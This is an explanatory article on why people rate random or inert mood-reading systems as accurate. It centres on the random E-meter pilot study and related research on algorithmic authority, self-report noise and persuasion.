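# Why users rate random and placebo mood-reading AI as accurate

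## What a sham mood tool is and what an accuracy rating measures

A mood tool is software that its makers say can infer how a person feels from writing, body signals, face or behaviour. Such tools appear in diary apps, on smartwatches and on social media, and developers often ask users how well they work. A few researchers have tested how informative those answers are by building sham systems, which they present as working but which either do nothing or produce output that carries no information about what they supposedly measure. In the best-known case, *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) told twelve people that an intelligent algorithm was interpreting the feelings in their writing. The system's gauge moved at random, but the median participant rated it "slightly accurate".

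### What mood tools are supposed to do

Mood-reading software for text gives a post an emotion label, such as relief or joy, or a score for how positive it is. For example, it might label "Handed in my thesis, now I can finally sleep" as relief. The software often uses a model trained on large collections of posts that outside readers, rather than the writers, sorted by emotion. Such a model learns how a post reads to a stranger, which may differ from what the writer felt. The person who handed in the thesis could have been lying awake worrying about the examiners' verdict.

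An everyday wearable example is the stress score on the Garmin Vivosmart 4, a consumer fitness watch. According to *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, the watch combines heart rate, heart rate variability (differences in the time between beats) and activity into a number from 0 to 100 every three minutes. Garmin labels anything up to 25 as rest and anything above 75 as high stress. The formula is proprietary, and too little detail has been published for anyone to reproduce it. Heart rate is also only loosely tied to feeling. Garmin notes that public speaking and running up stairs both raise the heart rate for very different reasons, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). Eiko Fried, one of the researchers on the watch study, says in Leiden University's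 *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) that a fast heartbeat fits excitement as well as fear.

### Measured accuracy, accuracy ratings and trust

Measured accuracy is how well a system's output agrees with an independent standard. For a mood tool, the usual standard is a mood report that the person gave before seeing the output. An accuracy rating is the user's own judgment of how accurate the system was, usually given on a seven-point scale. Trust is a willingness to depend on the tool, and satisfaction is a liking for it. People can have either for reasons that have little to do with whether the readings are right.

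A user's accuracy rating may not match how often an app agrees with her or whether she keeps using it. In an invented example, Dana writes a diary entry on twenty evenings and marks each day as good or bad before any software processes the entry. She marks fourteen days as good and six as bad. A working sentiment app agrees with her on seventeen evenings, but one of its three misses is labeling the day her dog died as good. When the developers ask how accurate it was, she gives it 3 out of 7, but she keeps it because its nightly reminder gets her to write. A friend's app, which labels the same days by coin flip, agrees with her on ten. Those ten include the evenings she remembers best, so she gives it a 5, but she deletes it because she dislikes how it looks.

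Raw agreement can mislead as well. An app that displayed "good" every evening would match Dana fourteen times out of twenty while containing no information about her at all. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if the tool's answers were unrelated to Dana's but both sets kept the same proportions of good and bad. For the app that always displays "good", both are 0.70, so kappa is zero. Kappa is also zero for the coin-flipping app if it labels half her good days and half her bad days as good. If the working app misread two bad days and one good one, p_o is 0.85, p_e is 0.60, and kappa is about 0.63.

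Real tools have tended to do worse than Dana's. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Outside readers and five language models from the 2024 generation then labelled the same posts. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models beat the human readers on most emotions, so part of the difficulty is probably that the posts do not always express what the writer felt. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover feelings the writer left out.

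The watch did even worse. Siepe and colleagues asked students four times a day, over 85 days, how stressed they felt at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, a one-point rise in felt stress went with a rise of 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point score. At that rate, a change from "not at all" to "very much" would go with a rise of about three points. The score can still be a fair measure of bodily arousal. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that Garmin's score correlated significantly with heart rate and its variability, but had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people felt.

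Accuracy ratings can change while measured accuracy stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran one experiment in which people checked a system that located objects in photographs, and two in which they checked a system that sorted texts by topic. True accuracy stayed constant, but participants came to think that the photograph system was getting worse and the text system was getting better. The researchers attribute this difference to subjectivity, since an object is either in the picture or not, while which words best reveal a paragraph's topic is partly a matter of opinion. Photographs and paragraphs differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but not settled. If it holds, mood tools would be closer to the text system, because mood is also highly subjective.

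Trust needs to be measured separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people observably do with a system's advice. Someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. People can even like a system less because it is accurate. Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed thirteen American social media users about emotion recognition for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*. One said she would probably be more comfortable with it if it did not work, and that accurate readings would feel "bizarre".

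### Why mood is an uncertain standard

Only users have direct access to their own moods, whereas anyone can check a navigation app's directions against a street sign. Springer and colleagues call their participants the true experts on their own moods. This makes a favourable rating of a random gauge seem odd, but users' expertise has limits.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect calmly and carefully. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks inward, finds no anger and says so. He reports that he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects. This anecdote persuades only someone who already accepts that his face was the better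 evidence. Still, most people will recognise the scene, and it is enough to suggest that a user's disagreement with a mood tool doesn't prove the tool has failed.

Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022) measured the noise in mood reports in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*. They repeated one emotion question within the same short survey and compared the two answers. They also used a second survey after a brief delay. The error came to almost a tenth of the scale, and to around 27% of the total variability in people's answers. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, this error limits how closely any mood tool can match people's reports. If 73% of the variation in the reports is real, even a tool that read mood perfectly would correlate with them at only about √0.73, or 0.85.

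That ceiling is still high. *Chasing consistency*, an experiment in which 1,398 people unknowingly went through the same string of wins and losses more than once, found moderate to good consistency in how they rated their feelings. Noise of this size cannot explain why the watch's scores had a standardised association of only 0.026 with felt stress. Siepe and colleagues instead point out that arousal can be pleasant and that "stress" means different things in physiology and in ordinary speech. They also noticed that more than half of all the watch's scores were 25 or below, with a suspicious threshold at exactly 25, the top of the band that means no stress. They can only speculate that the maker wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. People's ratings of their own feelings can also be consistent but wrong, since someone who is angry may deny it every time they are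 asked.

When people report their mood may also affect what they report. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings in two sets of recordings, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one set, speakers rated themselves right after talking, and agreement was about 0.30 on how positive they felt and about zero on how activated they felt. In the other, they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and the figures were 0.78 and 0.56. The researchers think the timing probably explains the difference, although the second set consisted of acted conversations, which may have made the emotions easier to see. Even so, people who have just watched themselves may partly be reporting what an observer would see. This suggests collecting the mood report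 before a mood tool shows its reading, since the reading may influence a later report.

### Random, inert, falsified and hand-operated systems

Researchers fake a working system in several ways, and the choice decides what they can learn.

A random mood tool displays output that has no connection with the user's mood. Springer and colleagues' gauge, the E-meter, is one example. Because the output is random, any high accuracy ratings must come from the tool's presentation, coincidence or the user. A study that tests only a random tool cannot show whether people would have rated a working one higher.

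An inert system does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would watch them through the webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but everyone went through the same procedure. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants read before some blocks of a letter-recognition task that the AI was now inactive, although it had never done anything. Using an inert system isolates the effect of belief on expectations, experience and performance. The deception is also hard to detect, because the system produces no readings that participants could notice are wrong. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people clicked back and forth between two targets with supposed AI support, and none suspected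 a deception even when the interviewers asked about it directly.

With falsified output, there may be a real signal, but the researchers invent or alter what the person sees. Psychologists call this false feedback. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw a heart rate lower than their own during a stressful task became less anxious. In another experiment it describes, researchers presented the same skin-conductance data as either stress or engagement. Such designs can test whether a reading changes the feeling it is supposed to measure. A random gauge is less suited to this because it does not push everyone in a chosen direction.

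A "Wizard of Oz" system has a hidden human operator. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method to a simulated airline ticket kiosk in 1971, and the name to a calendar program that J. F. Kelley simulated in 1983. The method lets designers watch people use a product that nobody can build yet, or that would cost too much to build for a trial. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) explores giving the operator's role to a language model. A mood tool of this kind differs greatly from the other designs because a hidden person who reads the diary entry can judge its mood. The output may therefore be quite accurate, and users are deceived only about who produced it. A good rating in such a study is evidence about the design and perhaps about the operator's skill, but it does not show that people will believe a reading that has no basis in what they wrote.

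Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies from placebo-controlled studies. A placebo study compares a sham system with a baseline that offers no purported help, to test whether belief has an effect. To test whether a system's function adds anything to that effect, a placebo-controlled study compares the sham with a functional system. Their search of the human–computer interaction literature found only four placebo-controlled studies.

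### Four readings of a favourable rating

All these designs share a weakness in that participants form their own ideas about what the study is for. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term demand characteristics for cues that let participants guess which answer the researchers hope for. These include the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Telling participants that an intelligent algorithm is assessing their writing, then asking how accurate it is, gives them a fairly strong cue about the hoped-for answer. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) notes that researchers often leave such cues uncontrolled in studies involving computers, partly because they assume that a computerised procedure is immune to some experimenter biases.

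There are broadly four possible explanations for why people rate an uninformative mood tool as accurate. People may expect anything called AI to be right, and so give its output more weight than their own judgement. A random reading will also often land close to how someone feels by chance, and the user reasonably counts the match in the tool's favour. The feedback could also change the feeling, so that a reading that was wrong when it appeared is roughly right by the time the user rates it. Finally, the ratings may mean little, because small samples, vague questions and demand characteristics can lead people to give a mild "accurate" with little conviction.

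These explanations can all be true at once, even of one person's answers on one form, and researchers combine them. Springer and colleagues, for example, draw on deference, confirmation bias and the human habit of finding patterns in noise, and they cite the false-feedback experiments as a further worry. The explanations can also overlap. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, argue that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences as well as polite answers. If so, a participant who picks up the hint that the gauge is right may come to feel what it displays.

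## The random E-meter experiment

The random E-meter grew out of research on diary apps that help people reflect on their feelings. Springer and colleagues had used data from two such apps to train models that predicted a writer's mood from a journal entry. Users of Echo recorded an experience together with their mood and looked back at the entry later, while EmotiCal forecast users' moods from the activities they logged. The researchers wondered whether showing the prediction as someone typed would make the writer think harder about how the events had affected them.

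People might respond to such a gauge because its readings were right, or because a web page had told them that software was interpreting their feelings. To get a baseline for the effect of presentation, the researchers kept the presentation but made the readings random. They already had reason to think presentation mattered. Whittaker had helped to study KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts, and its users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed. Deferring to a random gauge would clearly be a mistake, but deferring to KnowMe might not have been, because it did analyse what people had written.

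The researchers called their mood models "highly accurate", which was an overstatement if those models resembled the one they described a year later. That model explained about a quarter of the variation in mood scores in its test data, and its average error was almost one point on a scale from −3 to 3 (Springer and Whittaker, 2018, *What Are You Hiding?*). Even a working gauge would therefore often have disagreed with its users, so its designers needed to know how people would react when it disagreed with them.

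The paper first appeared in 2017 at *Designing the User Experience of Machine Learning Systems*, an AAAI symposium at Stanford.

### What participants saw

Participants opened a web page with a gauge, a text box and instructions. A sentence under the gauge said that it displayed the output of "an algorithm that assesses the positivity/negativity of your writing". The researchers' own summary of what they told participants is stronger, describing an "intelligent algorithm" that interprets feelings. It isn't clear where participants saw the word "intelligent", which isn't in the on-screen sentence. That sentence also mentions only the writing, not the writer's feelings. If someone wrote cheerfully about a bad week, the algorithm could be right about the writing but wrong about how the writer felt.

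The name "E-meter" may have made some people suspicious, because Scientologists use the same name for the electrical device in their spiritual counselling. *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, a short summary on Springer's website, tells readers to "take what you will from the name".

The page asked people to choose one event from each of the past three days that had affected them emotionally, and write a paragraph about how and why. This made the gauge more believable because the text was long enough for the gauge to move a long way and often expressed a mixture of feelings. Someone who writes about a promotion, a quarrel and a funeral will find some support in the text for almost any position of the gauge.

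### How the gauge moved

The gauge's needle jumped just after the user finished typing a word, so it was natural to think that the word caused the jump. It did, but the direction of the jump was unrelated to the word's meaning.

Using EmotiCal had taught people to learn from this kind of interaction. They could add "see a movie with a friend" to their plans and watch their mood forecast improve, or add "working alone" and see no improvement. Springer and colleagues call this experiential explanation, because people work out what a system does by trying things. People could experiment with the E-meter in the same way, but its ratings were random, so there was no pattern to discover.

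Only words of more than four characters moved the gauge. The researchers wanted the algorithm to appear to filter out words that carry little feeling, such as "is", "the" and "of". Real text-analysis software often discards such words. The working E-meter in Springer and Whittaker (2018), *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, also stayed still for many words, because it responded only to those in its model.

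Word length is a poor guide to emotional content. The paper's illustration of the page shows a nineteen-word sample entry about good news from the vet. Under the length rule, the gauge would move for "really", "Baxter", "going" and "after", but not for "good", "news" or "okay". "Love", "hate" and "sad" are also too short. A participant could easily miss this, because someone typing "really good" at normal speed would see the gauge move on "really" while already typing "good", and could reasonably take the movement as a response to the whole phrase.

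The last ingredient was drift. Each qualifying word moved the gauge at random, but with a small bias in one direction, so that it wobbled both ways while slowly trending positive or negative. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that each long word moves a 100-point gauge by two points, with a 60% chance of moving up and a 40% chance of moving down. The average movement is

2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 points per word.

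After ten long words, the gauge has risen by four points on average, with a standard deviation of about six, so random variation easily hides the upward drift. After a hundred long words, the average rise is 40 points and the standard deviation is about 20, so a gauge that started in the middle will nearly always finish in the positive half, whatever the person wrote. The drift grows in proportion to the number of words, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

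Early on, the gauge's wobble makes it seem to respond to particular words, and later its trend looks like an assessment of the whole text. An unbiased gauge with steps of the same size would finish near the middle more often, which might seem odd to someone who had just described three emotional events.

The wobble also spreads out the gauge's mistakes. Springer's doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), cites research in which people judged a system much more harshly when it made several errors in a row than when the same errors were spread out. Users would realize sooner that a gauge was inaccurate if it fell steadily throughout a happy story than if it fell overall but rose on every second or third word.

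The drift did not depend on the text, so it was bound to contradict some participants. The researchers wanted this because they expected it to produce expectation violation, the gap between the reading a user thinks is right and the reading the system shows. Earlier research had suggested that this gap strongly affects how people respond to algorithms. The researchers therefore built the E-meter to look plausible from word to word but end up clearly wrong for some users.

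### The participants and their ratings

Four of the twelve participants came from the researchers' own connections and mainly helped fix the presentation, wording and instructions. After each one, the researchers changed the system to deal with the problems that person had exposed. This is ordinary practice in interface design, but with a sham system it also removes whatever made earlier users doubt the system.

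The other eight were unpaid volunteers from r/SampleSize, a Reddit community where people post and answer surveys. The researchers collected no demographic information but assumed that the volunteers resembled Reddit users in general, who tended to be younger, more often male and more comfortable with technology than the wider population. Such a skew could affect the results in either direction. People who know more about software might be quicker to suspect a fake, but might also find it easier to believe that software can read mood from text.

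After writing, participants answered questions about the gauge's accuracy and its effect on their writing. They rated accuracy from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"), and the median was 5 ("slightly accurate"). Nearly twice as many people rated the gauge accurate as inaccurate.

Springer and colleagues call the study a small pilot, say that twelve people are far too few to represent a population, and report the accuracy ratings only "to satisfy curiosity". Springer and Whittaker later describe the result less cautiously, writing that users may believe random output to be "moderately accurate", a step up from "slightly". The phrase also appears in their paper *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) and in Springer's dissertation. The website summary makes a stronger claim, that many users could not tell the gauge was moving randomly, but the 2017 paper doesn't report asking them. Someone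 could rate the gauge "slightly accurate" while suspecting that it was crude, broken or fake.

One later detail suggests that participants did compare the gauge with their own judgment. In *What Are You Hiding?*, Springer and Whittaker mention that accuracy ratings were strongly related to expectation violation in the random version too. The further the gauge was from where people thought it should be, the less accurate they rated it. They give no figure, and with so few people any figure would be very uncertain. Still, this relationship is hard to reconcile with participants simply believing whatever the gauge displayed. The median rating could have been favourable because the gauge happened to finish close enough to many people's own view.

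### Users who tested the gauge

The researchers gave more weight to participants' comments than to their ratings. They sorted the comments into thirteen categories and grouped these into seven themes. They concentrated on two of the themes, users' attempts to test the algorithm and the difference between how people felt and how they came across in their writing.

Many participants experimented with the gauge as they wrote. Participant 9 noticed that it rose after "father" and again after "trust", and concluded that the algorithm was "obviously thinking family = nice". Both words were long enough to trigger a random movement. If upward and downward steps were about equally likely, the gauge would rise after two such words in a row about a quarter of the time.

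According to the researchers, Participant 9 had also convinced themselves that the E-meter was wrong, yet still described their expectations as confirmed. The researchers treat this as confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. The comment could also be a complaint. A person writing about a father who had broken their trust might say this to mock a program that counts nice words without understanding the story. In that case, Participant 9 did not believe the gauge was accurate but still believed it was reading the words, which would mean that people can believe a random system has a method even when they think the method is bad.

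Participant 3 tried something similar and saw the opposite result. They added a couple of positive words near the end of a strongly negative text, and the gauge hardly moved. They called this lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive", presumably because a few words shouldn't change a sophisticated algorithm's rating. Movement had seemed like evidence to Participant 9 that the gauge understood words, while the lack of it seemed like evidence to Participant 3 that the gauge understood context. Tests like these can't reveal that the gauge is random if people can explain either result in its favour.

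Participant 11 also reported "messing with it" to see whether more positive words would raise the rating, but the quoted comment doesn't include the result.

Springer and colleagues think a short experiment should have been enough to show that the gauge was random, and they find it absurd from an objective standpoint that people tested it and still thought it was accurate. They attribute this to the human tendency to look for patterns in randomness and to peripheral persuasion, in which people judge a claim by cues such as the prestige of its source instead of by its content. In their view, participants were trying to confirm what the web page had already told them.

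This may be too hard on the participants, because the tests they describe were weak. A participant who added a positive word and watched for a rise would see one about half the time with a random gauge, and more often if the gauge was drifting upward. Typing the same word several times would be more revealing, since a simple word-based algorithm should react the same way each time, but none of the quoted participants mentions trying this. Inconsistent movements still might not have shown that the gauge was random, because a more advanced algorithm could treat the same word differently in different sentences. Participants were also busy recalling emotional events, and nobody had told them that the gauge might be fake.

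### Users who excused its mistakes

Some participants found reasons for the gauge's misses. Participant 5 took the blame, writing "I did not give it enough to work with". That would be a reasonable explanation for a real mood model, which would usually do better with more text, but more text would only have given the random gauge's drift more time to build up.

The researchers' clearest example of confirmation bias is Participant 10, who first called the gauge "somewhat inaccurate" because one of their three events was negative. They then reflected that the other two were very positive and decided that "it was rather accurate". This reasoning is sound, because if two of the three events were very positive and the gauge ended on the positive side, its overall reading did match the text. Participant 10 had no way of knowing that the match was a coincidence, so a fair-minded person would have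 written the same comment as a biased one.

Springer and colleagues also say that participants were very likely to disregard contrary evidence, such as the gauge falling when they wrote something happy, because the system resembled AI. They give no example of someone dismissing a fall. Excuses like Participant 5's show that people were generous to the gauge, but not that its resemblance to AI was the reason, since people also make excuses for bathroom scales and weather forecasts.

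### Users who seemed to think it saw their real feelings

Three participants wrote as though the gauge might be detecting how they really felt, beyond what their words expressed. The researchers call this algorithmic omniscience, and it is their most worrying finding because it suggests that people may trust a machine over themselves about their own minds.

Participant 4 rated the mood of their own writing a 3 and said that the E-meter had given it a 1, which was more negative. They explained that their week had been mostly challenging, but that they had written largely about minor problems and some good things. They said that, "strictly from the writing", the gauge should have been close to neutral or only slightly negative. To the researchers, this suggests that Participant 4 thought the gauge had detected the bad week behind the mild text. But Participant 4 may just as well have been pointing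 out an error, since they said what the gauge should have displayed and, in the quoted comment, didn't credit it with detecting anything hidden.

Participant 8's gauge went "all the way bad", although one of their three memories was pleasant. They objected to this but conceded that they were not in a great mood, and they rated the gauge "accurate". They seem to have treated their current mood as evidence that the gauge worked, even though they had been told it would assess their writing.

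This still falls short of believing that the gauge is omniscient. The researchers had told participants that the algorithm was interpreting their feelings, so it was sensible to check the reading against those feelings. The page also mentioned their writing, so a reading that didn't match their feelings could still match what they had written, or the reverse. That would raise accuracy ratings even among people who never doubted that they knew their own mood best. *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems* still reports that some users seemed to think the system judged their emotions more accurately than they did, though the two quoted comments only weakly support that claim.

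### Missing details and missing comparisons

Another team would struggle to rebuild the E-meter from the paper. Springer and colleagues don't report how far the gauge moved with each word, how large the bias was, how they set the direction of the drift, or how many people saw it go each way. The direction matters because if most participants wrote about unhappy events and most gauges drifted downward, many readings would have matched the text by chance. The same accuracy ratings would be more surprising if the directions were balanced or mostly opposed to what people wrote.

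Changes during the pilot add to the problem because the twelve ratings come from at least four versions of the system. The researchers revised it between each of the first four participants, but they don't list the changes or report the pilot ratings separately. If they numbered people in order of recruitment, Participants 3 and 4, who made two of the most memorable comments, were acquaintances using unfinished versions.

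The study also had no comparison group. Besides testing a working gauge, the researchers could have tested the same random gauge with a plainer description, to see whether describing the algorithm as intelligent affected the ratings. Kosch and colleagues made a similar comparison in their first word-puzzle experiment, where they told a third of the 369 participants to expect no AI support. Without a comparison like this, Springer and colleagues can show that some people rated a random gauge favourably, but not that its description caused them to.

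### Explanations and audits

Springer and colleagues conclude that people trust algorithms far too much, and they worry about the consequences outside the laboratory. They suggest that users might too readily believe the 165,000 health-related apps then available from Google and Apple, and they mention Tesla drivers who ignored warnings to keep their hands on the wheel while using Autopilot. The Tesla comparison is loose, because Autopilot could actually steer a car, and drivers may have become careless after seeing it work.

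The researchers' immediate recommendation is for designers to explain algorithms better, by offering a short explanation first and then access to more detail about how the system works. They also want more research on how people learn about systems by experimenting with them, so that designers can use such experiments to give users realistic expectations. This would need care, because E-meter users experimented freely and often still overrated it.

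Short explanations carry a similar risk. The researchers cite evidence that such explanations build trust in an algorithm's results, but a sham system can have a convincing explanation too. The E-meter's explanation, in the sentence under the gauge, was false. Springer and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that users may demand much less of an explanation than designers had assumed. More detailed explanations would help only if they were true and users read them.

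Springer and Whittaker later developed the idea of layered explanation in *Progressive Disclosure*, this time with a working E-meter. They suggest that users may benefit at first from simplified feedback that hides potential errors while they form a rough idea of how the system works. This may suit a system that is usually right, but hiding a random system's errors would remove the main evidence that something was wrong.

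For the long term, Springer and colleagues propose that an independent regulator audit learning algorithms that make important decisions. They compare it to the American officials who check weights and measures, and say it would ensure that the "veneer of intelligence" does not conceal snake oil. Their experiment supports this proposal more directly than it supports their call for explanations, because if users can rate a random gauge as accurate, its accuracy has to be checked without relying on their ratings. An auditor could compare the gauge's readings with people's own earlier mood reports, a test the E-meter would quickly fail. A weak but genuine mood tool would be harder to judge, because mood reports are noisy.

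## The view that users defer to anything called intelligent

Springer and colleagues argue that people accepted the E-meter's ratings partly because the system that produced them seemed expert. Most people defer in the same way to blood tests and mechanics' diagnoses that they can't check, and they are usually right to. The researchers also note that people often have trouble interpreting their own moods and predicting how they will feel later. Someone who knows this about herself has a reason to take a second opinion seriously, especially from software that she assumes has learned from thousands of other people's diaries.

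The researchers use the term algorithmic authority for the weight users give an algorithm's judgments. The essay *better than they know themselves* (2025) links this authority to a common justification for relying on algorithms, that they can tell people more than people can figure out alone, even about themselves. Users who accept that justification will tend to treat a disagreement with the gauge as evidence that they are wrong.

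If E-meter users were deferring to the gauge, they should have rated it as accurate even when they disagreed with it, and sometimes changed their own view to match. They should also have thought less of the same readings if they came from a less impressive source. The E-meter study's evidence on the first point is mixed: some users excused the gauge's misses, but ratings fell as its readings moved away from what people expected. The study didn't compare the gauge with another source, so studies of personality portraits and personal predictions provide better evidence.

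### Two routes to persuasion

Springer and colleagues base their explanation on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who do so take the central route and judge the message by the quality of its arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability.

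On this account, E-meter users relied on cues because the page didn't explain how the algorithm worked. Springer and colleagues mention the prestige of the company behind an algorithm as one such cue, but the E-meter had no famous company behind it. Its authority had to come from being described as an algorithm and from a gauge that moved as users typed.

The theory fits less well on motivation. Springer and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, which found that personal involvement makes people attend more to arguments. The emotional events of one's own week are very personal, so E-meter users should have wanted to examine the readings, and several did experiment with the gauge. Perhaps they were willing but unable to work out what it was doing. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test here, because lack of motivation can explain users who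 ignore the gauge's errors and lack of ability can explain those who investigate and are still fooled.

A sharper test would measure how well the belief holds up. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that attitudes formed by the central route, through careful thought about the arguments, last longer and resist counterarguments better. If E-meter users had relied on cues instead, one good reason for doubt should have changed many of their minds. Springer and colleagues don't report giving anyone such a reason before asking for a rating.

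Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes to persuasion. They argue for a single process, in which people weigh a source's expertise like any other evidence. This makes deference look more reasonable. Researchers seldom invent algorithms, so a statement that one is assessing your writing is decent evidence that it is. Participants who believed the statement were wrong in this case, but they may have been following a sensible rule.

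### KnowMe and the reluctance to correct a portrait

Springer and colleagues' main precedent is KnowMe, which Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) describe in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* Unlike the E-meter, it was a working system. According to *You Are What You Post*, an article in the local newspaper Good Times based partly on interviews with the researchers, KnowMe sorted the words in a person's Facebook posts or tweets into categories that earlier research had linked to personality and values. It then ranked the person from 0 to 100 against the wider population on traits such as extroversion and neuroticism, and on values such as hedonism. Because few people can interpret such scores, the researchers also presented a paragraph describing the person's most defining traits.

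Lead researcher Jeffrey Warshaw interviewed eighteen volunteers from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area after they read their portraits on an iPad. All but one agreed that the program had captured their personality. One was "a little shocked" that it worked so well from so few tweets. Warshaw and colleagues report that people found the portraits "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. According to Springer and colleagues, this held even when people disagreed with a portrait or found it unflattering. One volunteer remarked, "that's who the system says I am".

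This is closer to deference than anything in the E-meter comments, because these users disagreed with the output and still left it unchanged. But the ranking gave them a good reason to hesitate. A woman may know that she enjoys parties without knowing whether she enjoys them more than 60% or 80% of the population. A program that has scored many people could estimate this more accurately than she can, even if she is the better judge of everything else about herself.

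Resignation may have played a part too. In each hypothetical situation, more than half of the volunteers agreed to share their portraits, including 10 of 17 in a mock job application, although many felt uneasy about it. Warshaw and colleagues saw signs of learned helplessness, meaning that people had stopped expecting any control over their data. People who felt that way might not bother to edit a portrait, whether or not they believed it.

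Users can also be right to trust a working system. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* reports that predictions from people's Facebook Likes correlated at 0.56 with their personality, while judgments by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. These figures show that a program can infer a fair amount about a person from an unpromising source, though they don't measure the accuracy of KnowMe, which analysed words instead of Likes. A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so users of even a good system can expect to find some errors.

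A more recent study found users much more willing to object. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, used a language model to profile how 20 employees of a large organization communicated at work. The employees first rated themselves on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot". The model then rated them on the same statements, using up to 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats, and a screen showed both sets of ratings alongside excerpts from the conversations.

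The researchers sorted 411 of the employees' reactions to parts of their profiles. In 141 the employee agreed with the model, and in 55 there was no clear decision. The other 215 were disagreements that the employee settled, keeping their own rating in 142 (66%), compromising in 42 (20%) and adopting the model's rating in 31 (14%). The researchers warn that five to ten cases in each category could be borderline or mislabelled, but that wouldn't change the overall pattern.

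Even the 31 who gave way weren't necessarily deferring. One employee saw examples of how much they talked and decided they had underestimated it, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Another said that the system's description of their personality at work was "better than my own assessment". That sounds more like the belief in an omniscient system that worried Springer and colleagues, but this description was based on three months of the person's messages.

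The two studies differ in too many ways to show why people resisted more in the second. These employees had already committed to a self-rating, and they may have been more used to AI's mistakes than people were in 2015. The excerpts probably also helped, because they gave people something specific to dispute, while the E-meter gave its users no evidence beyond the movement of the gauge. That would fit Petty and Cacioppo's theory, in which people who can examine the evidence rely less on cues.

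### The same prediction from AI, astrology and a personality test

KnowMe can't show whether people would have believed the same portrait from a different source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, comes closer to testing this. The 238 participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game. They started with $10,000 in virtual money and in each round divided their money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments. They then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality type and one on an AI analysis.

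Lee and her colleagues had written all the predictions in advance. Each opened with wording that suited its source. The astrological one mentioned the Moon's approach to Saturn, and the AI one mentioned "clicks, likes, and digital whispers". All three then made the same claim. Half the participants read that they relied on reason and would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

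Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including validity (whether it was convincing and accurate) and reliability (whether they trusted its source). In Lee's statistical model, a favourable AI prediction had a baseline validity of 5.10. This baseline is for a woman with a bachelor's degree, not an average for everyone. Validity was 0.66 points lower when the prediction came from astrology, but the study detected no clear difference between AI and personality psychology.

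The gap between AI and astrology is evidence that the source matters, because the central claim was the same. It doesn't show that AI has any special authority, since a personality test did just as well. It also doesn't show that AI raised anyone's belief, because no participant read the prediction without a source. The mention of Saturn may instead have lowered belief in the astrology version.

The reliability ratings are harder to reconcile with the deference view. If people believed the AI's prediction because they trusted the AI, they should have trusted it at least as much as they believed the prediction. Instead, they rated reliability 0.91 points lower than validity. Typical readers of a favourable prediction found it fairly convincing but were close to neutral about the AI, as we would expect if they had compared the prediction with their own opinion of themselves and liked the result.

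Whether the news was good mattered more than where it came from. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity, nearly twice the gap between AI and astrology. A second model in the thesis, which allowed this effect to vary with people's characteristics, puts the difference at 1.37. The plain averages across all three sources show the same pattern:

| Quality rated (1 to 7) | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction |
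|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

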